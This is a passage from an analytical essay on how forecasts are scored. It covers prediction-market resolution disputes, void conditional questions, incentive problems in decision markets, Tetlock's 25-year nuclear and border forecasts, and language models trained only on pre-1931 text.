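A dispute a few months later concerned timing. A Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last week of May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June (Frances, *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*). Polymarket then added a note that confirmation also had to arrive by the deadline, so the sale did not count. According to Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*, 1,838 accounts had bet a total of $3.8 million that Strategy would sell.

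Experienced traders defended the decision, saying that contracts might never be fully settled if late information could count. That is a reasonable argument for a cutoff, but the cutoff changes what the score measures. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of a sale was right about the company but would get a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

Polymarket sends contested cases to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, most of them anonymous. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* found that, in nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. UMA also penalises people who vote with the minority. UMA says this encourages correct decisions, but the penalty also gives voters a reason to guess how others will vote.

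Language models can usually reproduce these votes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web access on 259 disputed contracts, and the best model matched the final ruling in 89.6% of cases. That figure measures agreement with the voters, who may be wrong. One well-known dispute was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* notes that he wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit and that the BBC called the outfit a suit. The voters ruled that he had not worn one, so a model that agreed with the BBC would be scored as wrong.

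Disputes are much harder to predict from the rules alone. The best model Wen and colleagues tested was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mahrous ranked contracts by risk more successfully, using their topic and source as well as their wording, but reviewing the riskiest 5% would still catch only 27% of disputes. Checking questions before launch therefore can't prevent most disputes.

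### What wrong answers do to a score

Suppose a forecaster says 90% for events that really do happen 90% of the time. With correct records, the expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Now suppose the resolver records the opposite answer for a random 5% of questions. The share recorded as yes falls to

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

and the expected score becomes

0.86 × 0.01 + 0.14 × 0.81 = 0.122

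The score is about a third worse, although the forecasts haven't changed. For an honest forecast of q, an error rate of e adds e(2q − 1)² to the expected score, so the score worsens most for confident forecasts.

| True chance and honest forecast | Expected score, correct records | Expected score, 5% reversed | Forecast with the best expected score when 5% are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
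| 70% | 0.210 | 0.218 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 | 86% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.058 | 94% |

Wrong records can also change which forecaster appears better. If a rival says 85% for the same events, the honest forecaster should win by 0.0025 on average. If 5% of the answers are reversed, the rival wins by 0.0015 instead. A model trained on these records would learn to be too cautious, and a forecast above 95% would never be the best one to give.

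The errors in the FutureSearch sample were probably less harmful than this, because only two of the four reversed an answer. At a 2% reversal rate, the honest 90% forecast would score about 0.103. In the other two errors, the resolver answered a question that had no answer, and the effect depends on which answer it chose.

The calculation also assumes that errors are random. Researchers who know the rate of random errors can correct the average score for it, but correcting for a resolver that tends to miss obscure events is harder. Suppose it records a no for one in ten sanctions decisions that happened, but never records a yes for one that didn't. Decisions with a true chance of 90% will then appear to happen 81% of the time, and a model trained on those records will learn to underestimate their probability.

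## Conditional questions whose condition never occurs

A conditional question can be precise, short-term and easy to check, and still never get an answer. Metaculus (2023) introduced its paired questions with an example about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if Bing had at least 5% of the search market in March 2024, and a 44% chance if Bing had less.

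Metaculus' *Will Bing's search engine market share be at least 5%* (2023) resolved No in April 2024, which voided the 56% forecast. PhilippSchoenegger's *Will Alphabet's (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?* (2023) resolved No in January 2025, nearly two years after the pair launched. A forecaster who left the 44% forecast unchanged would have had a Brier score of 0.44², or about 0.19.

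That score doesn't measure the 12-point gap between the two forecasts, which is what made the pair interesting. Someone who said 90% and 44% because they thought Bing's success would be a disaster for Google would have got the same score as someone who said 44% twice because they thought it would make no difference. Metaculus introduced the pairs partly so that forecasters could discuss and score such differences of opinion, but only one forecast in each pair can ever be scored.

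### How pairs in the Conditional Cup resolved

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament of conditional questions that ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024. Metaculus planned about 60 pairs, one a week, and the tournament lists 50 questions. In a set of eleven pairs, the condition failed in eight and held in two, and both forecasts in the other pair resolved as Ambiguous. These eleven are not a random sample, so they give only a rough idea of how the pairs ended.

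Whenever a pair resolves properly, one forecast counts and the other is void. The void forecast tends to be the more interesting one, because people write conditions about events that would matter a lot if they happened, and most such events don't happen. The failed conditions in these eleven pairs included Metaculus questions about UN troops in Gaza and Taurus missiles for Ukraine. One of the two conditions that held, according to Metaculus, was simply that Benjamin Netanyahu would remain Israel's prime minister through 2024.

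The loss matters most when the two forecasts are far apart. In one pair, 140 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a war between the United States and Iran before 2025 at 15% if Israel carried out a deadly attack on Iran before 2024, and at 2% if it didn't. The condition wasn't met, so the 15% was never scored. NMorrison (2024) asked again with a deadline of May 2024 and got forecasts of 8% and 1%, but the condition again wasn't met. Little was lost when Donald Trump stayed on the primary ballots, because Metaculus forecasters had given him almost the same chance of winning the Republican nomination either way, 98% if a state removed or blocked him and 99% if none did.

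The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, as ACAPS's *Four scenarios for the US Israel Iran regional conflict* (2026) records. By then every deadline in the two Iran pairs had passed, so the 15% and the 8% stayed void. Later deadlines might not have helped much, because the two countries launched the campaign together, which gives little evidence of whether an attack by Israel alone would have led the United States to join.

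The Ambiguous pair was about whether fighting between Israel and Hezbollah would cause 1,000 deaths before 2025, with and without an Israeli invasion of Lebanon. Metaculus scored neither forecast, probably because nobody could settle whether the invasion condition had been met, so there was no way to tell which forecast to score. The death toll was probably not in dispute, because the same question resolved Yes in the pair about Netanyahu.

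A void forecast is easy to confuse with one that is still waiting to resolve, because both appear in the data as a missing answer. Anyone building a training set should keep the waiting forecasts and drop the void ones. For example, in 2023 Metaculus suggested a pair of questions about whether the United States would go to war with China by 2035, one if China's economy overtook America's by 2030 and the other if it didn't. In December 2026 the condition can still occur, so both forecasts are worth keeping. If China hasn't overtaken the United States by the 2030 deadline, the "if yes" forecast becomes void, and the other may not resolve until 2035. Researchers can avoid the wait for ordinary questions by using past events, but this doesn't recover void forecasts, because no archive contains the outcome of a condition that never occurred.

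### Several conditions at once

Each extra condition reduces the share of questions that get a score. Suppose a drug company asks whether a new medicine will earn $1 billion if regulators approve it, a rival's trial fails and insurers agree to pay. If the three conditions are independent and each has a 30% chance, all three hold in

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7% of cases. Of 1,000 such questions, about 27 would produce a score. Telling a sound 70% forecaster from a rival who says 60% takes roughly 340 scored questions, as the opening section showed. With one 30% condition, that means asking more than 1,100 questions. With three, it means asking about 12,600.

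Conditions are often related, which can make them more likely to all be met. If approval has a 30% chance, and each of the other two events has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, all three happen 19% of the time. The company could also ask for the chance that all three events happen *and* the drug earns $1 billion, a question that always resolves. But in the independent case, at least 97.3% of the answers will be No, and when the answer is No because the three events didn't all happen, it can't be used to judge whether the forecaster understood the drug's sales.

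### When the forecast decides which condition occurs

So far the forecaster has had no influence over the condition. In that case a void forecast is wasted, but it doesn't reward dishonesty. Let c be the chance that the condition occurs, q the true chance of the outcome if it does, and p the forecast. If a void forecast counts as zero, the expected Brier score is

c × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

If c is fixed, the best forecast is still p = q. This changes when someone acts on the forecast, because c then depends on p.

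The shop's adviser in the opening section, who did better by lying about the price cut, was in this position. The same numbers apply to a company that funds whichever of two projects has the higher stated chance of success. Suppose its adviser believes project A has a 60% chance and project B a 5% chance. If the adviser reports honestly, the company funds A, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.24. If the adviser says 1% for A, the company funds B instead. The expected score falls to 0.0475, which is better for the adviser, but the company's chance of success falls from 60% to 5%.

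The adviser scores well because B's failure is predictable. Forecasting a near-certain failure earns as good a Brier score as forecasting a near-certain success, so an adviser who can influence the choice gains by steering the company towards the option whose outcome is easiest to predict.

Paying advisers for improving on an earlier forecast changes which option they favour, but doesn't remove the problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, sets of prediction markets, one for each possible action, in which bets on the actions not taken are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets put the chance of finishing on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

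If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved B's forecast. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, the slower developer. The expert is then paid for correcting A's forecast, an expected gain of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 on the Brier score.

Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. According to Chen and colleagues, the pair showed that no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best policy for every expert in a decision market when the decision maker picks the action that looks best. This holds even for experts who consider only their current forecast and don't plan to mislead others in later rounds.

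Othman and Sandholm found that the right payments can at least get a single expert to reveal which action is best. Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder discuss a simple version in which the expert recommends an action and gives no probabilities. If the company pays the adviser $100 when the funded project succeeds, recommending A is worth $60 on average and recommending B is worth $5, so the adviser recommends A. An outcome reward can therefore work for advice that never states a probability, provided that everyone agrees on what success is. But the company learns only that the adviser prefers A, not whether A's chance of success is 60% or 6%, which it might need to know to decide whether to fund anything. It is also unclear how to pay several advisers who disagree.

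### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

Chen and colleagues' repair has two parts. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option that was chosen. If option a has probability d and its forecast has an expected score of s, it contributes

d × (s / d) = s

to the adviser's expected total. The d cancels, so the adviser can't gain by making one option more likely than another. In expectation, each forecast counts exactly as if the company had tried every option.

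Suppose the company funds the better-looking project 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. An adviser who reports honestly, with 60% for A and 5% for B, has an expected total of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. If the adviser says 1% for A, the company funds B 99% of the time. But A is now funded 1% of the time, and when that happens the adviser's expected score on it is

0.59² + 0.24 = 0.588

which is then divided by 0.01. The expected total is

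0.99 × (0.0475 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.588 / 0.01) ≈ 0.636

so lying is now more than twice as costly as honesty.

Random choice isn't enough without the division. If the company used the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, with the same 99-to-1 lottery, the liar's expected score would be about 0.053 and the honest adviser's about 0.238.

Every option must also have some chance of being chosen. Suppose an option has none, and two advisers differ only in what they believe about it. Both then expect the same payment from any given report, because the forecasts they disagree on are never scored. No payment can therefore make each of them strictly prefer to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any scoring rule.

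The repair has two drawbacks. The company sometimes funds the worse project, and the adviser's scores become extremely noisy. In the 99-to-1 example, a lie is penalized only when the company funds A and A succeeds. This happens in 0.6% of cases, and the penalty is then about 98. An honest adviser can also receive a large penalty through bad luck. If the company funds B and B succeeds, the honest 5% forecast receives a penalty of 0.95² / 0.01, or about 90.

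Making the worse choice rarer reduces the first cost and increases the second:

| Chance of funding the worse-looking project | Chance that the funded project succeeds | Standard deviation of an honest adviser's score | Largest penalty an honest adviser can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.63 | 9 |
| 1% | 59.45% | 2.0 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 903 |

If the company always funded A and scored only that forecast, the standard deviation would be about 0.1. With the 99-to-1 lottery it is about 20 times larger, so measuring the adviser's average score as precisely takes roughly 400 times as many decisions, far too many for a company that funds a few projects a year. A model making millions of small recommendations could produce enough scores, but each rare large score would pull its training sharply in one direction. *Decision Market Based Learning For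 Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses scores of this kind to train software agents on simulated choices.

When the scores are payments, the decision maker also needs a budget for the rare large ones. Chen and colleagues find the smallest workable chance for each option by taking the largest payment it could require before reweighting and dividing it by the budget. If that payment is $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, every option needs at least a 2% chance, and the decision maker can give all the remaining probability to the favourite. No budget is large enough if an option's chance can shrink to zero.

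Advisers also have to believe that the company will follow the lottery. A manager who draws the worse developer has a strong reason to draw again, and an adviser who expects this faces the original problem again. Chen and colleagues call following the lottery "simply not credible behavior" for a manager and say that decision markets probably need a more believable method before anyone can use them in practice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem.

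People accept random choice much more easily when it decides what to check rather than what to do. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project in which people bet on whether published studies would hold up if other scientists repeated them. Repeating every study would have been too expensive, so most of the bets would never have paid out. One simple rule gives each study a 5% chance of being repeated and multiplies the payments by 20 when it is. If the lottery selects a dull study, the only harm is the work of repeating it.

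### Forecasting a proxy instead

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose a way for a decision maker to score advisers while always choosing the option that looks best. The advisers forecast evidence that the decision maker already holds but keeps private. This evidence exists whichever option is chosen, so the decision can't void a forecast.

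Suppose the manager has run a small trial of project A. The trial gives a good result two-thirds of the time if the project would succeed, and one-third of the time if it would fail. An adviser who thinks that A has a 60% chance of success should forecast a good trial result with probability

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.53

and the manager can work backwards from 53% to 60%. An adviser who believes this but reports 34%, to make A look almost hopeless, adds about 0.04 to the expected Brier score. The manager can impose that penalty without funding either project.

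In the simulations, a group of learning agents using this method did about as well as a calculation with all their information. However, the researchers had designed the evidence to be informative, and each agent's evidence was independent of the others' given the true outcome. The method scored advisers without using outcomes, but the simulated manager still needed to see whether each chosen option succeeded in order to learn how to turn forecasts into decisions.

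A manager without private evidence could pay one adviser a share of the profits to report a signal honestly, and have the others forecast that signal. Wang and Pfeiffer also suggest comparing two advisers' reports. This type of scoring, which needs no outcomes, comes up again under forecasts to 2100. In every version, someone must keep the evidence secret and report it truthfully, and the advisers must not collude.

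The private evidence is a substitute measure, so advisers are rewarded only for knowledge that helps them predict it. An adviser might know that a key supplier is about to go bankrupt. If the manager's trial measured only whether customers liked the product, that knowledge wouldn't help the adviser forecast the trial's result. The adviser would have no reason to mention the bankruptcy, even though it could decide whether the project succeeds.

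### Whether a conditional forecast measures a cause

Even when a condition occurs and the forecast is scored, the result doesn't show that the condition caused the outcome. In another Cup pair, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Bitcoin passing $100,000 by 2025 at 24% if Trump won the 2024 election and 3% if he lost. He won and Bitcoin passed $100,000, so the 24% forecast resolved Yes. Bitcoin might have passed $100,000 even if he had lost, but the forecast for that case is void and can't provide a comparison.

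Having many such cases doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose a shop's sales rise in 80% of the weeks when it cuts prices and 40% of the weeks when it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% and 40% is perfectly calibrated. But if the shop cuts prices only in holiday weeks, and sales would rise in 80% of those weeks at any price, the cuts have no effect. Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts would train it to say 80% and 40%, and a manager who read the difference as the effect of a price cut would be misled.

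People often want conditional forecasts because they have a decision to make. In *Possible Worlds Series*, amanda@ought writes that every decision involves an implicit conditional forecast, but admits that it is hard to tell where the causality comes from. Anders_H argued in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) that this difficulty undermines *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets.

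The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In one example, Tesla's chair is deciding whether to dismiss Elon Musk, and traders bet on the share price in each case. Suppose that dismissing a chief executive would add $5 to a $300 share, but that a chair with a grudge would lower the price by $50 either way. Traders think there is a 60% chance of a grudge if the chair dismisses the chief executive and a 5% chance if not. The price conditional on dismissal is then 305 − 0.6 × 50 = $275, and the price conditional on no dismissal is 300 − 0.05 × 50 = $297.50. The market appears to show that dismissal would lower the share price by $22.50, although it would raise it by $5.

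Letting the market make the decision would make the chair's motives irrelevant, but Dynomight argues that prices could still mislead, using an example with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B lands the same way on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The market flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. If traders expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes, they will pay nearly $1 for a bet on it, because they win if B always lands heads and get their money back if it doesn't. According to Dynomight, traders did bid B far above A when Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market.

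That result is less damaging than it sounds, because B's price became accurate once B's nature was known, and the market then led to the right choice. A commenter on Dynomight's post made the related point that traders can safely overpay for an option only while it seems unlikely to be chosen, because they can't count on a refund once their bids might make it win.

Dynomight then devised a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a small chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that B's nature is revealed. Let x be the price of a bet on B before either happens. If the market closes first, it flips B, and the buyer gains 0.59 − x on average. If B's nature is revealed first, the buyer gains 1 − x with probability 0.59 and otherwise gets a refund. The fair price makes the average gain zero:

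(0.59 − x) + 0.59(1 − x) = 0

This gives x ≈ 0.74, so if the market closes early, B is flipped even though A is one percentage point more likely to land heads. But even if the chance that B was the heads coin were only 45%, its fair price would be about 62 cents, and it would be flipped instead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices are badly biased in both coin examples. He says the bias arises because new information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He has discussed this problem since 1999 and thinks organisations can usually avoid it. They can let people with inside knowledge trade, and announce the time of a decision just before making it. If the time is uncertain, they can hold a market before each possible decision and include waiting as a third option. In the daily coin game, this option would let traders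 take account of what they might learn tomorrow without inflating the price of B today.

Hanson's remedies work for the coins, where everyone knows what might be revealed and when. They seem harder to apply to a company's board, because a chair with a grudge has little reason to trade on it and directors may not be able to say when they will decide. Dynomight also offers a proof that if bets are cancelled whenever the final price is too low, no change to the payments will make traders always bid what they believe. Two traders can agree about every case in which the bet goes ahead and disagree about the cases in which it is cancelled. Any payment rule gives them the same incentives, even though they have different beliefs about the coin. Chen and colleagues' proof that every option needs some chance of being chosen relies on the same fact.

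Both sides accept that choosing at random removes the bias. A lottery doesn't depend on a chair's grudge or on late news, so its results can show what the selected options cause. The shop could toss a coin each week to decide whether to cut the price, and after enough weeks the difference in sales between weeks with and without the cut would be a fair estimate of its effect. Tesla's board can dismiss a particular chief executive only once, so even if it decided by lottery, it would see the result of only one choice.

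## Twenty-five-year forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

The shop manager's question about nuclear weapons could take 25 years to resolve. The psychologist Philip Tetlock put similar questions to forecasters in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project on forecasts of one to five years. The last of these long-range forecasts reached its end date in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

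### What the forecasters were asked

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers classed four of the 1988 group as experts on the spread of nuclear weapons because those four had spent a good part of their careers on the subject. In the 1997 group, eleven had written about nuclear weapons and nine about secession, civil war or border disputes. The rest were well-educated generalists.

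The weapons question was how likely a state was, within 5, 10 and 25 years, to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons and to back this up with at least one test explosion. The 1988 and 1997 lists both included Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Libya, Egypt, Turkey, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, Germany, Sweden, South Africa, Nigeria, Brazil and Argentina, as well as any terrorist group. India and Israel were listed only in 1988, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan only in 1997, which made 21 questions each year. India had exploded a device in 1974 but hadn't declared itself a nuclear power. Israel has never officially admitted having nuclear weapons, so its question resolved as no.

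The 40 border questions were asked only in 1997. Some were about whether part of a state, such as Canada, Spain or Sudan, would break away. Others were about whether force or negotiation would move a border, such as the one between Russia and Ukraine.

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly but do change. Nobody could fairly expect a forecaster to name the American president 25 years ahead, and predicting that Iceland won't build nuclear weapons takes no skill.

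### Experts did better on weapons but not on borders

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 weapons questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%) resolved yes. The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score for forecasting every question with the same probability, equal to the share that later resolved yes, which nobody could have known at the time.

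| Horizon | Weapons, experts | Weapons, non-experts | Weapons, base rate | Borders, experts | Borders, non-experts | Borders, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The weapons experts were better than non-experts at telling which states would test a weapon, not simply more alarmed. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the states that went on to test one and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Forecasts above 50% were wrong 23% of the time for experts and 45% of the time for non-experts.

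Experts had no advantage in forecasting border changes. They assigned an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%. Border forecasts also got worse faster than nuclear weapons forecasts as the horizon lengthened. Each extra year added about 0.005 to the Brier score for borders, compared with 0.002 for weapons.

The experts' long forecasts also fitted their short ones better. If a state has a 20% chance of testing a weapon in any five years, and that risk stays the same, its chance over 25 years is

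1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The weapons experts came closest to the calculated values.

Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy declined more slowly among forecasters who did well early on, so five-year results might serve as a substitute measure for 25-year accuracy. But after five years only one of the 42 weapons questions had resolved yes, the 1997 question about Pakistan, so there was almost no evidence for grading the forecasters at that point.

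### Weaknesses in the study

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's faults. The groups were small, with only four weapons experts in 1988. Participants spent about a minute on each state. The researchers had no test of expertise, so they relied on participants' own accounts of it.

The probability scale was also too coarse. It moved in steps of ten percentage points, and forecasters were told to write zero if they thought the chance was nearer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This rounding hardly changes the Brier scores, since a 4% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores only 0.0016. But forecasters gave the same answer for a 4% risk as for a one-in-a-million risk, and the difference matters a great deal for rare disasters.

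Sceptics about long-range forecasting can also object that the researchers chose easy questions in a calm period of history. Tetlock and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the weapons experts stayed ahead even when the researchers counted only the states that tested weapons, or those states and Iran, as hard cases. This addresses the complaint that the experts did better only on questions where the answer was obviously no, but it also makes the result depend on very few countries.

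### Three events in a generation

The five weapons questions that resolved yes came from three events. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice because they were on both lists. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so those two events were hardly independent. The nine border questions that resolved yes also overlap. Ethiopia appears in three of them, and Russia and Serbia in two each.

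In their main statistical test, Tetlock and colleagues compared experts and non-experts across 126 combinations of question and horizon, and estimated the chance of so large a gap arising by luck at less than one in a thousand. The test assumes that the combinations are independent, but only ten combinations resolved yes, all because of the same three events, so the evidence for the experts' advantage is weaker than the test suggests. The averages and spreads they report imply that, at 25 years, the five questions that resolved yes produced slightly more than half of the experts' lead.

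Ranking individuals is harder still. A forecaster in 1997 answered 21 weapons questions, two of which resolved yes within 25 years. Suppose two people gave the same answers except on Pakistan, where one said 90% at every horizon and the other said 50%. The bolder forecaster's average Brier score is better by

(0.25 − 0.01) / 21 ≈ 0.011

This is about half the gap between the expert and non-expert groups, so one good guess about a single country can be mistaken for half the benefit of expertise.

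Training a model this way would be impractical. *FutureWorld* collects about 320 usable answers a day. Tetlock's weapons and border questions produced 246 in 34 years, counting all three horizons, and most of those were "no" answers that nearly everyone expected. A larger project could ask about more subjects, but it would still wait 25 years for its last answers, and the model would be long obsolete by then.

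### Why expertise might have helped with weapons

The journal that published the study invited three political scientists to comment. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) summarises their arguments and replies. In *What is predictable?*, Treisman (2024) suggests that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone knows them. Building a bomb requires particular materials, skills and political decisions, while borders can change in many unrelated ways.

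Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suspects that generalists reasoned too simply from threats, assuming that a state with dangerous neighbours and good engineers will sooner or later want a bomb. The forecasts give this some support. Generalists put Saudi Arabia's chance at 14% over 25 years, against the experts' 6%, and Taiwan's at 7% against 1%. But they gave Iran a slightly lower chance than the experts did, which doesn't fit this explanation.

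The reply adds another measure of accuracy, the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen yes than to a randomly chosen no, so guessing scores 0.5. Between the 5-year and 25-year weapons forecasts, experts fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and generalists from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The experts' 0.97 means little more than that they usually ranked India, Pakistan and North Korea above the other countries on the list. The commentators wrote their explanations after the results were known, so a proper test would need new events and another 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues raise the idea of a follow-up from 2024 to 2049, which could provide one.

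Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are worth grading, since good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to war on a scale not seen since 1945. People often count this as a failure, but Mearsheimer had assumed that the NATO alliance would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". This is too generous, because NATO survived and so the forecast was never tested. It should not be scored, like the void forecasts in Metaculus' conditional pairs.

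### If Iran had built a bomb

In 2022 the researchers asked which alternatives to the previous 25 years of history were at least moderately plausible. They found only one among the nuclear cases, an Iranian bomb. They then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022.

Experts had given Iran an average 25-year chance of 52%, and non-experts 46%. Because Iran didn't test a weapon, the experts' average forecast has a Brier score of 0.52², or 0.27, and the non-experts' has a better score of 0.21. If Iran had tested one, which both groups thought was close to a coin toss, the experts would have had the better score, 0.23 to the non-experts' 0.29.

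This change slightly increased the experts' advantage across all the weapons questions, from 0.40 to 0.43. Tetlock and colleagues measure the advantage as the average lead divided by how much the lead varies between questions. When they also imagined that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, the advantage fell to 0.36, because experts had thought the spread of weapons to Saudi Arabia and Iraq less likely than non-experts had. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues say that the advantage would quickly disappear if an Iranian bomb set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond. Their own calculation shows a much smaller effect, so weapons would have to spread well beyond those four states to eliminate the advantage.

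The experts' record on nuclear war is more fragile. In 1997 they put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and non-experts at 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts' average score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

The lack of a war doesn't show that the experts were right to worry less. Even if the risk had been 5% *every year*, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war would have been

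0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%

Tetlock and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the true annual risk was 5% or a billion times smaller. With thousands of daily questions, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but history runs only once. A forecaster who is wrong about a single large risk may therefore never find out, and one who gives a sound forecast of an unlikely event may still look foolish.

To make forecasters take rare disasters more seriously, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score. When an event happens, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the stated probability, so a 1% forecast gets a penalty of 4.6 and a 10% forecast gets 2.3. This gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss a catastrophe, but the larger penalty applies only if the catastrophe happens. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that forecasters practise on simulations, which can run many times and so reveal the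 true probabilities of events in the simulated world. These match the real probabilities only if the simulation is good.

### Why most older forecasts have no score

A researcher could instead try to grade the forecasts for the year 2000 that people made long before Tetlock began. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for a grant-making organisation, looking for forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, but found it hard to learn much from them.

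Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It didn't say how accurate they had to be, or how many days ahead they had to cover, so one reader could call the prediction right and another could call it wrong.

Other forecasts were precise but lacked a definitive record to check them against. One 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the actual number, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A forecaster can't be sure that an agency will still count the same thing in the same way decades later.

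Most of the forecasts also came without probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. If half of a forecaster's predictions came true, the average score would be 0.25 had each been given a 50% chance, but 0.41 had each been given a 90% chance.

A good score means little if the questions were easy, and Muehlhauser rarely found a simple method or a second group of forecasters to compare the forecasts with. The organisers of even the best-known exercises apparently never went back to check the results. In 2019 he knew of no large, varied study that avoided these problems. In March 2023 he added a note pointing to Tetlock's 25-year results, which have precise questions, probabilities and comparisons, but only a few events.

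### Training a model only on old text

Another possible shortcut is to train a forecaster on text that leaves out the last few decades. A model trained only on text written before 1931 could forecast events up to 1955, and a program could compute its reward at once. This would extend the method in *Future-as-Label* from weeks or months to 25 years.

By late 2026 researchers had built several such models. The largest described here is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which is about half that size. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), also describes other models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, including the Ranke-4B family. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a set of small Polish models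 trained on text from up to 1918.

Finance researchers have built models with much later cutoffs, one for each year from 2000 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such models that can follow instructions, and presents their results as a cautious lower limit on how well a model can forecast without information from the future.

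In an early test, Levine and colleagues gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the text was under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This doesn't yet test forecasting, because a sentence about a television broadcast might be improbable due to its vocabulary, even if the event itself was predictable. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting past events as future work, and neither team has trained its model with rewards for long-range forecasts.

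These models are also weak by current standards. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. More old text would help, but the supply is limited, and scanning errors waste much of it. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions.

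### Leakage from the future

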